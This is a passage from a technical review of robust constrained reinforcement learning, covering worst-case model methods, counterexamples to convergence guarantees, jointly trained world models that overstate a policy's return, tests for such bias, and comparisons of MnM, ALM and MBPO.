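The agent looks for the highest threshold $y$ at which some policy has $\Delta_y(\pi)\le0$. An inner loop improves the policy for the current $y$, and each update follows the gradient of whichever requirement is further from being met. An outer loop runs a binary search over $y$, raising it if the inner loop succeeds and lowering it otherwise. Because the method never adds the two gradients, they cannot cancel within an update.

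In the gamble with the safe option, the outer loop first tries a threshold of $y=0.5$. The smallest possible violation is 0.11, so the loop lowers the threshold to 0.25, which is achievable with 0.075 to spare. It then tries 0.375, which fails by 0.02, and converges to the correct solution, $y=0.35$ with $x=0.75$.

Kitamura and colleagues tested the method on random environments with five constraints. It found policies that met the constraints with a low objective cost in all three settings: a finite set of models, a rectangular set and a single model. A Lagrangian method failed to find a policy that met the constraints on the rectangular set, and a version of it that averaged past policies failed on the finite set.

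### A counterexample to the epigraph guarantee

The 2024 paper also claimed that the inner loop always gets close to the smallest violation. A correction since added to the paper withdraws this claim and the main guarantee that depends on it. The proof equated the smallest gradient among the worst models with the smallest average of their gradients, but these can differ. For example, gradients of −1 and 1 are both nonzero, but their average is zero. When two models are equally bad for the current policy, updates that alternate between them can cancel over time, even though no single update combines their gradients.

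*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two models and one cost. We can picture it as a robot moving between two rooms joined by a corridor, with a cost of 1 for passing through the corridor. In the first model, action A always leads to room 1. Action B keeps the robot in room 2 if it is already there, and otherwise sends it through the corridor to room 2. The second model swaps the room numbers. Each run starts in room 1 or room 2 with probability 0.45 each, or in the corridor with probability 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

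A robot that always chooses A passes through the corridor only if it starts there, so its cost is 0.1. One that always chooses B may also have to cross the corridor once from its starting room, so its worst-case cost is 0.505. If this second robot instead chooses A 1% of the time in room 1, its cost falls by about 0.0004 in the first model but rises by about 0.07 in the second, where A takes it out of a room it could have stayed in. The same change in room 2 raises the cost by about 0.07 in the first model and lowers it by about 0.0004 in the second. Every small change toward A therefore raises the worst-case cost, so gradient search stays near B even though always choosing A has a lower cost.

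With a budget of 0.2, an agent that starts with B would conclude that no policy is safe, although A is. This failure is less dangerous than the one in the gamble, where using a single adversary led to accepting a policy that was over budget. Here the agent still computes the worst-case cost correctly and rejects B, so it loses return but does not accept an unsafe policy.

Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a finite set of models is NP-hard, even though evaluating any one policy is easy. Most computer scientists expect that no method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, so a better search rule probably won't either. Deciding whether any policy satisfies the constraints of a robust constrained problem is also NP-hard, even when the set of models is rectangular. That result covers problems with a collection of cost functions and appears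 to leave open the case of one return and one budget. It casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' remark that extending their method from one constraint to several is straightforward.

The 2026 paper also weakens Wang and colleagues' criticism that Russel and colleagues follow the wrong gradient because they ignore how the worst model changes with the policy. When the worst model is unique, the gradient of the worst-case cost is the policy gradient with that model held fixed. The change in the model has no first-order effect because the model already maximises the cost. The more serious fault in Russel and colleagues' method is that it evaluates both return and cost in the same model.

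### Mirror descent and primal-only methods

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, update the policy with mirror descent, which penalises large departures from the current policy. In its common form, each update multiplies the probability of an action by an exponential of its estimated value and then rescales the probabilities. The adversary changes the transition probabilities in a similar way while staying inside the uncertainty set. With exact values and gradients, the error in the weighted sum shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ updates, or exponentially if the objective also rewards randomness in the policy. When the agent estimates values from samples, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T^{1/3}$.

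In their formulation, the adversary chooses the model and the multiplier together. This would handle the gamble correctly, because the adversary could choose $q=0.6$ and attach an unlimited penalty to the violation. But their algorithm keeps the multiplier fixed while it searches for the model, then updates the multiplier from the cost in that model. It would therefore settle on 0.4, as a single adversary did before, and faster convergence would not change that. They also infer strong duality from Slater's condition, which the two 2025 papers on duality dispute for robust problems. In their experiments, mirror descent scored significantly better than the baselines on a return that subtracts a penalty for violations, but this measure can favour a high-return policy even if it exceeds the limit.

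Primal-only methods avoid the multiplier. The 2025 paper with the duality counterexample introduces RRPO, adapted from an earlier algorithm that raises return while the policy is within its cost limits and lowers cost otherwise. RRPO applies this rule to worst-case values, so a duality gap cannot affect it. Under certain conditions, it provably converges to a nearly optimal policy within the limits. Given the hardness results, RRPO cannot solve every problem efficiently, so some problems must either fail those conditions or take too long to solve.

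### Two models, two searches, or optimism for return

The most direct remedy is to train two adversarial models, one to lower return and one to raise cost. Each policy then needs simulated runs in both, which roughly doubles the computation for simulation. Bossens and Nitanda list a 2024 method, RC-PO, that searches for separate worst-case dynamics. The bounds also hold only if each adversary has found its worst model. A cost adversary that has only reached $q=0.45$ predicts a cost of 0.45, which is still below the real cost. Bossens starts his adversary at the ordinary model and gradually strengthens it, because facing the worst case immediately can disrupt learning. After such training, a full search for the worst cost is needed before anyone relies on the bound.

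A learned adversary is also hard to keep inside the set, because it influences which states come up in simulation. Bossens notes that if training measures the adversary's distance from the data only on the adversary's own trajectories, the adversary can learn to visit states where that distance is small. He therefore measures the distance on randomly chosen states and actions. His method uses one penalty weight for all of them, so the adversary may still leave the set at some of them. The cost bound is then too cautious, but it remains valid if the adversary's cost is at least as high as the worst cost in the set.

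A second option is to search a single uncertainty set twice, as R3C does. In a small environment with a rectangular set, the agent sorts the possible next states by value and moves as much probability towards the worst as the set allows. It does this once with return values and once with cost values. In the gamble, the two searches move 0.1 of probability in opposite directions. This calculation gives the exact worst cases without training an adversary.

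For larger tasks, R3C compares a few simulators with different physical settings. Mankowitz and colleagues prove that the two estimates converge for a fixed policy, but they don't prove that training finds the best policy. Bossens points out that the method can feasibly use only a few simulators, such as four, so the real dynamics may differ from all of them.

This option can still be overcautious, because R3C may choose a different simulator at each step. Suppose four simulators each predict a 10% chance of a fall, at a different step in each. Every simulator predicts 0.1 falls per run, but choosing the worst simulator at every step gives 0.4. A limit of 0.2 would then rule out the policy, even though it meets that limit in all four simulators. The agent could avoid this by running each simulator for the whole run and taking the highest total, but the calculation would no longer be step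 by step, and the search for a good policy would be harder.

Combining the bounds into one score adds more caution. For any policy,

$$\min_{q\in\mathcal Q}\bigl[J_r(\pi,q)-\lambda J_c(\pi,q)\bigr]\;\ge\;L(\pi)-\lambda U(\pi).$$

At $\lambda=0.5$, the gamble scores 0.2 on the left and 0.1 on the right. No single model in the set produces the score of 0.1, so it is too low as an estimate of the worst possible trade-off, although the two bounds are each correct.

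The third remedy is to be optimistic about return and pessimistic about cost. LAMBDA, the method of *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022), learns a distribution over models. It trains separate value estimates for return and cost on simulated trajectories and uses the highest value of each among several sampled models. It then updates the policy and the multipliers and collects more real data. Most of the extra computation is the simulation in each sampled model, and the agent doesn't need to train an adversary.

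In the gamble, this approach would predict 0.6 for both quantities if the samples covered the whole range. Optimism about return leads the agent to try actions whose return is uncertain, so it doesn't miss a good policy just because the first data happened to be discouraging. Pessimism about cost keeps it away from actions that may exceed the budget. The predicted return is not meant to be a lower bound, so users who need a guaranteed return from the finished policy must compute it separately.

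The cost estimate is reliable only if at least one sampled model predicts a cost as high as the real one. If the distribution is well calibrated, the real cost behaves like one more draw from it, so with five sampled models it has a one-in-six chance of exceeding all five predictions. Reducing this chance to 5% requires 19 models. Sampling more models also raises the highest predicted cost, which makes the agent more cautious.

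### When one adversarial model is enough

One model gives both bounds when the same outcomes lower return and raise cost. For the robot at the gap, the model with the highest plausible fall rate gives both the lowest return and the highest cost of jumping. An adversary will choose this model under any positive multiplier, so the weighted sum is safe to use.

For longer tasks, the next states from each state and action must be ranked in opposite orders by future return and future cost. Opposite rankings are enough for rectangular sets that limit the total probability moved, because the worst distribution then depends only on the ranking. They may not be enough for sets that limit the KL divergence, where the worst distribution also depends on how far apart the values are. If there are only two possible next states, opposite rankings are enough for both kinds of set.

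Ranking models by return and by cost often gives opposite orders when an accident ends the task, but not when cost builds up over time. If a robot incurs a small energy cost at every step, a fall that ends the run early lowers both its return and its remaining cost. The model with the lowest return then includes many falls, while the model with the highest energy use includes few. A limit on falls and a limit on energy can therefore require different models even for the same robot.

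Training is also easier when the same model is worst for both return and cost. Kitamura and colleagues (2026) prove that gradient search reaches a nearly optimal policy if every policy has a unique worst model and runs can start in every state. The epigraph method with one budget meets the uniqueness condition if, for every policy, return and cost have the same unique worst model. However, the number of updates in the proof grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{36}$ at $\gamma=0.99$, so the theorem does not give a practical training time.

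Penalising the adversary for moving away from the ordinary model can make its worst-case model unique. If the penalty is applied separately for return and cost, the adversary may still choose a different model for each. The penalty also lowers the predicted cost. In the gamble, subtracting the KL divergence between the adversary's model and the 50% model reduces the maximum predicted cost from 0.60 to 0.58, and the agent must add the difference back to restore the bound.

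The condition is reversed for methods like LAMBDA, which are optimistic about return and pessimistic about cost. One model can do both if the outcomes that raise return also raise cost, as they do in the gamble. For the robot at the gap, LAMBDA would need one model with a low fall rate to estimate return and another with a high fall rate to estimate cost.

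## Testing whether the model overstates the policy's results

A policy can earn more reward in the model than in reality because it exploits errors in a model trained without regard to reward. The same gap can appear because the model's training objective favoured errors that make the policy look better. Exploitation can occur with any learned model, and it often shrinks once the training data includes the policy's own experience. Errors favoured by the training objective can persist however much data is added.

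### Exploiting a model trained only to predict

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy to grasp a box by its soft handle and lift it. The policy trained entirely inside a video model learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured play on the real robot. Nothing in the model's training favoured a high return, but the policy still learned to exploit the model's errors. In one case, it moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box moved towards it without being touched.

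How much a policy exploits a model also depends on how it searches. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a model-simulator gap, which is the real distance from the goal after executing a plan minus the distance the model predicted. The paper compared two ways of planning routes through a maze with the same kind of model. When gradient descent adjusted the actions, the predicted distance fell but the real distance did not, so the gap grew as planning went on. When the planner sampled many plans and kept the best ones, there was almost no gap. A model that passes a test with one planner may therefore fail with another.

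Several recent methods keep updating the model as the policy changes. *WoVR* (2026) does this for robot policies that act on camera images and instructions, and the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) says it treats the simulator's reliability as the central bottleneck. *HaWMPO* (2026) also scores how far an imagined trajectory departs from reality and uses the score to train the policy. *ObsSpec* (2026) trains a tool-using agent and its model on the same runs, but the model learns only from the observations that actually occurred. Training a model alongside a policy leads it to overstate the policy's results only if the model's objective rewards the policy's success.

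### Which training schemes reward favourable errors

| Training scheme | Can the policy exploit errors? | Does training reward favourable errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | Yes | No |
| Policy leads, with the implicit term | Yes | Yes, through the data the policy collects |
| Model trained for the real return of its policy (OMD) | Yes, where real data are missing | No, but it tolerates errors that leave the policy's choices unchanged |
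| MnM with the correction term | Yes, through the classifier's errors | Yes, less the correction |
| MnM-approx | Yes | Yes, and the policy's reward contains no correction |
| Adversarial model | Only as far as the uncertainty set allows | No, it rewards unfavourable ones |

The incentive for a leading policy is the least obvious. Suppose the robot's model is too small to tell a wide gap from a narrow crack, so it predicts one landing rate for both. In reality, half the jumps over the gap succeed, and all the hops over the crack do. Landing across the gap earns 10, walking round it earns 8, and hopping over the crack earns nothing. If the robot jumps the gap once per run and never hops, a model fitted to its data predicts a return of 5. If it also hops over the crack four times per run, 4.5 of its 5 attempts succeed on average, so the model predicts a 90% landing rate and a return of 9. That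 is more than walking round would earn, although the real return is still 5.

If the policy is the leader and follows its total gradient, it will learn to hop, because each hop raises the predicted landing rate at the gap. With four hops, the predicted cost of the jump is 0.1 falls, which is within the budget of 0.2, but the real cost is still 0.5. The model is trained by ordinary likelihood throughout, and the policy produces the favourable error by choosing the data. The algorithms of Rajeswaran and colleagues don't give the policy this incentive, because they drop the implicit term, and a hop earns nothing when the model is fixed.

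When the model leads and minimises prediction error, the implicit term rewards a different distortion, in which the model can lower its loss by steering the policy, through its predictions, towards states that the model predicts accurately. This may reduce the return, but it does not favour overstating it.

### Pucks that move towards the gripper

MnM's best model is tilted towards high returns, so in theory it overstates the return of any policy whose results involve chance. Eysenbach and colleagues also observed favourable errors in practice. In a task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the model predicted that the puck would move towards the gripper before the arm had touched it. In a task with a simulated running animal, the model made the animal more likely to stay upright after tripping. Both tasks are deterministic, so an exact tilted model would equal the real dynamics. But a neural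 network cannot represent those dynamics perfectly, and its remaining uncertainty allowed the tilt to favour good outcomes. Eysenbach and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in the real world, which is much more complex than any model of it.

They regard such errors as useful, since a puck that drifts towards the gripper makes the reward easier to find. But the errors are dangerous when there is a cost limit, because counting the animal's falls in that model would give too low a number, as the covariance formula implies.

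The puck also moves much like the humanoid's box, although the humanoid's model was not trained to help the policy. A picture of an object drifting into a robot's hand therefore shows that the model is wrong, but not why. Attributing the error to joint training would require running the same policy in a model trained for likelihood on the same data.

Eysenbach and colleagues argue that using a tilted model does not overstate return, because the correction term offsets the tilt. They also compared value estimates on a drawer-opening task. The likelihood-trained baseline's estimates rose very high early in training and then fell, which suggests that its policy was exploiting errors in the model. The jointly trained agent's estimates were more accurate and more stable.

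The first part of this reply is a theorem. The drawer comparison doesn't test it, because it used MnM-approx, whose policy maximises the original reward. Other features of the program may explain its accurate value estimates. Each simulated run lasted one step from a real state, so errors had little time to build up, and longer runs lowered performance on this task. The model's training ignored value for the first 200,000 batches and then used the lower of two value estimates. In three of five training runs on the drawer task, the model's prediction error was also far below that of the likelihood-trained model, and in the other two the model seems not to have converged. The result shows that a model trained partly for value need not inflate the policy's value estimates, but it doesn't show whether the correction would have worked.

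### How accurate the classifier must be

The correction is only as good as the classifier that estimates it. MnM adds the classifier's log-odds, $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$, to the reward at every step. If these are too high by $\varepsilon$ on average, the bound on the logarithm of return is too high by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the shift is 1, which multiplies the certified return by $e\approx2.7$. A policy with a real return of 100 could therefore receive a "lower bound" of 272. A log-odds error of 0.01 is small, equivalent to the classifier outputting 0.5025 where the right answer is 0.5. To keep the inflation under 5%, the average error in the log-odds must stay below 0.0005. Inflation is lower with a shorter horizon, and at $\gamma=0.9$ an error of 0.01 inflates the return by about 11%.

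The bound that subtracts cost from a ceiling is even more sensitive to the same classifier's error, because it multiplies that error by the whole ceiling. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 110, an average error of 0.0001 per step lowers the upper bound on cost by about 1.1, which is more than five times a budget of 0.2.

Errors that average to zero over all transitions can still inflate the certified return, because training tends to favor transitions that the classifier scores too highly. Suppose the model can choose at each step between ten equally good next states, and the classifier's errors on them are independent with a standard deviation of 0.01. The state with the highest score has an expected error of about 0.015, so always choosing it multiplies the certified return by 4.7. The policy selects actions in the same way. The model and the policy then both exploit the classifier's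 errors, even if the classifier was well calibrated on its training transitions.

Common training tricks can introduce much larger errors. Eysenbach and colleagues smoothed the classifier's labels for modelled transitions by 0.1, which presumably set their target at 0.1 instead of 0. The best possible classifier then outputs

$$C=\frac{p+0.1\,q}{p+q}.$$

For a perfect model, the classifier's probability is 0.55, so the log-odds are 0.20 instead of 0. At $\gamma=0.99$, this would make the certified return too high by a factor of several hundred million. Nobody relied on a certified return, but the classifier could not be used to compute one after training.

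Smoothing also weakens the penalty on the model, because a transition that never happens gets a log-odds of −2.2 instead of minus infinity. Suppose a jump always fails in reality, and a landing is worth 10 more than a fall. With the best possible classifier under smoothing, training settles where a landing and a fall get the same score, and there the model predicts a fall in fewer than one jump in 2,000.

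A quick check can catch some of these faults. The ratio $p/q$ must average 1 over the model's own predictions, because the real probabilities add up to 1. A classifier whose estimated ratios average 1.22, as they would under this smoothing, fails the check. But a classifier that outputs 0.5 for everything passes, so passing doesn't show that a classifier's estimates are accurate.

### What remains without the correction

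MnM-approx drops the correction and keeps only the model's two-part score, so its predicted return is no longer a bound. The units of reward affect how far the prediction can exceed the real return, because the value part of the score grows with the rewards and the realism part does not. In the earlier example with returns of 1 and 4, the prediction was 3.86 and the real average was 2.5. Dividing all rewards by 10 lowers the prediction to 2.72 in the original units, and multiplying them by 10 raises it almost to 4.

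*Optimistic World Models* (2026) avoids most of this dependence. It adds a term to the training of DreamerV3, a widely used latent model, that makes imagined outcomes more probable when they lead to better returns than expected. The excess over the expected return is divided by the typical spread of returns whenever that spread exceeds 1, so the strength of the effect depends little on the units. This optimism is deliberate and is meant to encourage exploration.

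### Optimism that new data correct

Deliberate optimism has a longer history in theory, where it goes by the name of reward-biased likelihood. The agent chooses a model that fits the data well and also promises a high return. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, trace the idea to Kumar and Becker in 1982, whose method fitted the model and the policy in separate steps. Their own method, MEX, uses one objective for both:

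$$\max_{q,\,\pi}\Bigl[J_r(\pi,q)+\eta\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal D}\log q(s'\mid s,a)\Bigr].$$

The weight $\eta$ controls how much the data influence the objective. As $\eta$ grows, the method approaches ordinary likelihood training followed by planning. The method deliberately overestimates return when the agent has little data, so its predicted return does not guarantee the policy's real return.

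MEX comes with a guarantee about learning over many episodes. Let $J^*$ be the best real return, and let $\ell(q)$ be the log-likelihood of the records under a model $q$. The real dynamics, paired with the best policy, are among the candidates, so the chosen pair must score at least as well:

$$J^*-J_r(\pi,q)\;\le\;\eta\,\bigl[\ell(q)-\ell(p)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side can be positive by chance, when the chosen model fits the records better than the real dynamics do, but it falls as the data reveal the model's errors. The policy's real shortfall is the left-hand side plus the amount by which the model overstates the policy's return. To control the overstatement, Liu and colleagues assume that a model that fits past records cannot keep being badly wrong about the new policies chosen with it. They also assume that the candidate models include the real dynamics. The total shortfall over $K$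 episodes then grows roughly as $\sqrt K$, so running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the average shortfall per episode to about a tenth.

The robot at the gap shows how this happens. With $\eta=0.1$ and no records of jumps, MEX chooses a model in which every jump lands, so the robot jumps. Suppose falls and landings then alternate. After 18 jumps and nine falls, the chosen model still predicts a fall rate of only 8%, because its high predicted return outweighs its poor fit to the records. After 20 jumps and ten falls, the poor fit outweighs the predicted return, and the robot walks round the gap from then on. Once jumping has no higher predicted return than walking, optimism about jumps no longer raises the predicted return, so the chosen model predicts the recorded fall rate of 50%.

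The sum over records corrects the model because each new record adds to the weight against a false prediction. By contrast, even with unlimited data and an exact classifier, MnM's best model still makes good outcomes too probable, because its objective rewards a fixed degree of tilt. New data can correct the classifier and the value estimates, but they will not correct the number of falls that a tilted model predicts.

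### When the error is expensive to expose

The robot fell ten times in the 20 runs MEX took to correct its model. That is 0.5 falls per run, 2.5 times the limit of 0.2, while the model it was using never predicted more than 0.08. A return guarantee counts those runs as a temporary loss that later runs make up for, but later runs do not undo a fall.

With $\eta$ raised to 1, the robot falls only once in two jumps, but it can give up on jumping too soon. If only 10% of jumps fail but the first one is a fall, the robot with $\eta=1$ immediately switches to walking and loses the better option, whereas with $\eta=0.1$ it would try again. A separate, pessimistic estimate of cost like LAMBDA's helps here.

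Amigo and colleagues also exposed the model's errors by running the policies that exploited them on the real humanoid. They then retrained the model on recordings of these runs, which totaled 4.4 hours over seven rounds. The fifth round was the longest, so the first few repairs had not fixed everything. The updated model no longer predicted that the box would teleport, and the final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 real trials. Amigo and colleagues describe their approach as a safe proxy for training on a real robot, but repairing the model required running the robot with policies they knew relied on false physics. That is acceptable when the worst outcome is that the robot fails to grasp the box.

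Retraining the model on data that expose its errors does not always remove them. Agrawal and colleagues corrected their planner's trajectories in a simulator and retrained the model on the results, but gradient-based planning did not improve. The predicted outcome still varied almost as erratically with the actions as before. Planning improved when they trained the model on states and actions altered slightly to make its predictions as bad as possible, which made the predicted outcome vary more smoothly. Collecting more data from the exploiting policy is a reasonable first remedy, but the gap needs to be measured again afterwards.

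When the data are fixed, the agent can't reveal the model's errors by trying actions. If the records contain no jumps, the MEX objective selects a model in which every jump lands, and no trial contradicts it. Chen and colleagues warn that training a model on fixed data to raise imagined return can make it diverge from the real dynamics, and they cite published results in which such methods did worse than methods that didn't alter the model this way. Their own model is adversarial, so it risks excessive caution rather than overstating the policy's results. They find that an earlier method, RAMBO, is too cautious.

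### Four tests, with sample numbers

Suppose a jointly trained model predicts that 10% of jumps end in a fall, when the real rate is 25%. The finished policy always jumps. The model predicts a return of 9 and a cost of 0.1, but the real return is 7.5 and the real cost is 0.25, which exceeds the budget of 0.2. Four tests could reveal these errors. It makes sense to run them in order of the harm they might cause.

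The safest test uses recorded transitions that played no part in training. For each one, the tester takes the average next-state value the model predicted and subtracts the value of the state that occurred. Positive value errors and negative cost errors favour the policy. With 200 held-out jumps, 50 of which ended in falls, the average value error is +1.5, with a 95% margin of about 0.6, and the average cost error is −0.15, with a margin of 0.06. Absolute or squared errors would show that the model is inaccurate, but not that its errors favour the policy.

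This test can also help tell the two faults apart. On held-out records from earlier policies, a likelihood-trained model should have a signed value error near zero, even if the current policy exploits its errors elsewhere. A model whose training favoured valuable outcomes wherever they were possible should overestimate value on those records too.

Over a long horizon, per-step errors too small to detect easily can add up to a large total error. By the telescoping lemma, the total overstatement is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average error over the states and actions the policy visits. At $\gamma=0.99$, a cost error of −0.002 per step understates the total cost by about 0.2, which is the whole budget. If single-step errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a test on 10,000 independent transitions has a margin of error of about 0.002, as large as the error it needs to detect. The test also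 misses anything the records do not contain, and it depends on value estimates that may be wrong.

Next, the tester trains a separate model by maximum likelihood and runs the finished policy in it. Suppose the new model predicts a return of 7.6 and a cost of 0.24, where the first model predicted 9 and 0.1. The differences show that the policy's success depended on the first model, but not whether that model was biased in the policy's favor or the policy exploited its random errors. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence than disagreement, because models trained on the same records share the same gaps. If the records contain no jumps, both models may predict a safe landing.

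The new model's confidence in its predictions also doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. Amigo and colleagues compared their large video model with a smaller latent model. The spread of predictions was 0.67 times the actual error for the large model but only 0.28 times for the small one, so they call the small model confidently wrong. Policies trained entirely in the small model failed every trial on all three real robots.

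The third test follows the gap between modelled and real results during training. It needs real runs at regular intervals, and might produce figures like these:

| Share of runs in which the policy jumps | Return in the model | Real return | Cost in the model | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 7.75 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 7.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Return in the model rises while real return falls. At the middle row, a tester could detect this before the policy exceeds its budget, but would need about 70 real runs to distinguish a gap of 0.75 from chance, and about nine of those runs would end in a fall. The tester should track cost separately because errors in return can cancel out, unlike errors in cost. For MnM, the uncorrected return in the model should exceed the real return by design, so the tester should compare the real return with the certified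 one instead. A certified return above the real one suggests a problem with the classifier.

The last test measures real cost directly. Suppose a run contains at most one fall, and the aim is to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 20% of runs include one. In 100 independent runs, the policy passes if it falls at most 13 times. A policy that really falls in 25% of runs, as in the example, has less than a 1% chance of passing. The tester can stop at its fourteenth fall, which would come after about 56 runs on average. A very safe policy can pass after only 14 runs if none includes a fall. For a budget of 0.01, the same standard requires 299 runs without a fall.

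Real trials are the only one of the four tests that does not depend on a model, but they can reject good policies. A policy that falls in 18% of runs is within budget but would pass only about 12% of the time. Trials can also approve a bad policy if the tester tries enough policies. Among 20 policies that each fall in exactly 20% of runs, about one will pass by luck, so the chosen policy needs a new set of trials. The result also applies only to the conditions of the trials, so a robot that passed on a dry floor may fall more often on a wet one.

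## Comparing joint training with likelihood-trained baselines

Real trials can show that a policy achieves the return its model predicted and stays within its cost budget. Showing that the joint objective caused these results requires a second agent, trained on the same task, whose model learns by maximizing likelihood. Published comparisons of this kind usually change several things at once, and the main papers on joint training report return but not cost.

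### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The two agents should use the same policy-learning algorithm, real data and network sizes, with about the same amount of computation and equal tuning. Tuning is a particular problem when the data are fixed, because researchers often choose settings by trying the resulting policies in the real environment, even though an offline agent is supposed to train without access to it. On a task with a cost limit, those trials can cause accidents that are not included in the results tables.

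Results also vary with the random seed, which sets the networks' starting weights and the agent's early exploration. If the two methods were equally good, every run of the new method would still beat every run of the old one by chance one time in 20 with three runs each, and one time in 252 with five runs each. Detecting small differences takes far more runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 1,000 points, as they do on some simulated walking tasks, a tester needs about 63 runs per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 500 points.

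Return and cost both have to be measured in the real environment. In the earlier example where 15% of jumps end in a fall, a robot that jumps earns a return of 8.5 and one that walks round earns 8. Ranking by return alone puts the jumping robot first, although it exceeds its cost budget of 0.1.

The agents should also differ in only one component. MnM-approx trains its model on a score that combines the realism of a transition with the value of the next state, and only the value term trains the model to help the policy. To test that term, researchers would need a classifier-only agent, whose model is trained only to produce realistic transitions. If this agent did as well as MnM-approx, the joint objective would have added nothing.

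### Online results from 2020 to 2022

The usual baseline in these years was MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Janner and colleagues published in 2019. MBPO trains an ensemble of models by likelihood and uses them to generate short simulated runs that start from real states. It then trains a policy on those runs with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that can also learn without a model.

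Eysenbach and colleagues compared MnM-approx with MBPO on three locomotion tasks from the OpenAI Gym benchmark and four manipulation tasks from ROBEL, a benchmark for low-cost robots. They used at least three seeds. On the Gym tasks, MnM-approx performed about as well as MBPO and better than VMBPO, whose curves they took from the VMBPO paper. MBPO did poorly on three of the four ROBEL tasks and often did worse than SAC. MnM-approx outperformed MBPO on all four, with p-values of at most 0.03, and outperformed SAC on two.

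This is one of the better-controlled comparisons. Eysenbach and colleagues implemented both MBPO and MnM-approx with the same policy update and the same ensemble of five models. They tuned the number of updates per real step separately for each method, choosing 40 for MBPO and 20 for MnM-approx on the Gym tasks and equal numbers on the others. The methods still used different amounts of computation, partly because MnM-approx also has to train a classifier, which has about as many weights between its two layers of 1,024 units as all five models have between their hidden layers.

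The harder problem is that MnM-approx added the classifier and the value term together. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that it did better on ROBEL because its model was more accurate. But on one screw-turning task they measured, its model's squared error fell steadily yet stayed slightly above that of a likelihood-trained model, and MnM-approx still earned more reward.

One possible reason is that training on squared error favours average predictions. If a finger either turns a screw or slips off it, predicting an outcome halfway between the two gives a low expected error, even though that outcome never happens. A classifier can recognise such a prediction as fake, so training against one could make the model more useful even without the value term. The value term may also have helped, but separating the two effects would require an agent trained with the classifier but without the value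 term, which the published comparison does not include.

On the same task, Eysenbach and colleagues tried two other ways of training a model to suit its intended use. One added a loss for errors in the value of the predicted next state, and the other gave recorded transitions more weight where the policy's value estimates were high. Both did poorly. This hints that the classifier mattered more than accounting for value in the model's training, but the evidence comes from a single task, and the researchers may have tuned their own method more than the ones they reimplemented.

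Rajeswaran and colleagues isolated a different component, the order and size of the updates. They tested four schedules with five seeds on tasks that included turning an object with a robot claw and rotating a pen in a 24-joint hand. All four used the same kinds of network and the same policy-gradient algorithm. The agent learned every task steadily under the policy-led and model-led schedules, and faster under the policy-led one. Simultaneous small steps eventually came close to a 100% success rate but needed much more data, about as much as SAC. Under the fourth schedule, which computed the policy's and the model's full best responses to each other, the agent made no consistent progress.

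The model trains by likelihood under all four schedules, so these results are not evidence for a joint objective. They do show that a likelihood-trained agent can perform very well or very badly depending on its schedule, so a poorly scheduled baseline would make any competing method look better than it is. Rajeswaran and colleagues also report that their policy-led agent needed half as much data as MBPO on Gym tasks. That comparison used curves from the MBPO paper, and the two agents also differed in their policy algorithm and the length of their simulated runs. The policy-led agent's runs lasted hundreds of steps, while MBPO's lasted only a few.

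ALM has the largest reported gains. Ghugare and colleagues trained it for 200,000 real steps with five seeds and compared it with scores from earlier papers. Their main baseline, SAC-SVG, also improves its policy by passing gradients through a learned model, but trains that model to reconstruct observations. The table gives average returns and standard deviations. Its ALM and SAC-SVG results both use three-step simulated runs.

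| Task | ALM | SAC-SVG | SLBO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (simplified) | 5,306 ± 437 | 472 ± 85 | 1,377 ± 150 | 1,470 ± 794 |
| Four-legged robot (simplified) | 4,887 ± 1,027 | 3,833 ± 1,418 | 200 ± 40 | 548 ± 146 |
| Running animal | 10,789 ± 366 | 9,220 ± 1,431 | 1,097 ± 166 | 3,460 ± 1,326 |
| Walker | 3,006 ± 1,183 | 878 ± 1,533 | 207 ± 108 | 166 ± 1,318 |

ALM did best on these four tasks but not on a fifth, a hopping robot. Its lead on the humanoid is far too large to be due to chance. On the four-legged robot, its lead over SAC-SVG is only about as large as the standard deviation of ALM's scores, so five seeds are too few to tell which method is better.

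Ghugare and colleagues credit the gains to training the model and the representation on the policy's objective. To test one alternative explanation, they gave ALM the same bonus for random actions that SAC-SVG uses, and ALM still scored 4,747 on the humanoid. But SAC-SVG's model is also recurrent, meaning it carries memory from step to step, while ALM's is not. The ablations described earlier suggest that ALM gains more from making representations predictable than from training them for return.

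In another test relevant to whether the bound itself matters, Ghugare and colleagues restricted ALM's classifier to a linear function, which can represent the true log ratio only in special cases. ALM still performed well, so its high scores don't depend on an accurate correction term and aren't evidence that the term is accurate.

ALM matched the data efficiency of MBPO and of REDQ, a model-free method that uses an ensemble of value networks. It also learned the full humanoid and four-legged tasks, on which MBPO failed. ALM took about a tenth of MBPO's time per real step and reached near-optimal returns in about half of SAC's time. It was initially six times faster than REDQ, but only twice as fast after Ghugare and colleagues rewrote REDQ's code to train its ensemble in parallel.

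Much of this speed comes from ALM training no ensembles and making only 3 updates per real step, compared with 20 for REDQ and 20 to 40 for MBPO. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that ALM doesn't need an ensemble because its representations are easy to predict. Testing that would require training an ALM agent with an ensemble and an MBPO agent with a single model, each with the same number of updates.

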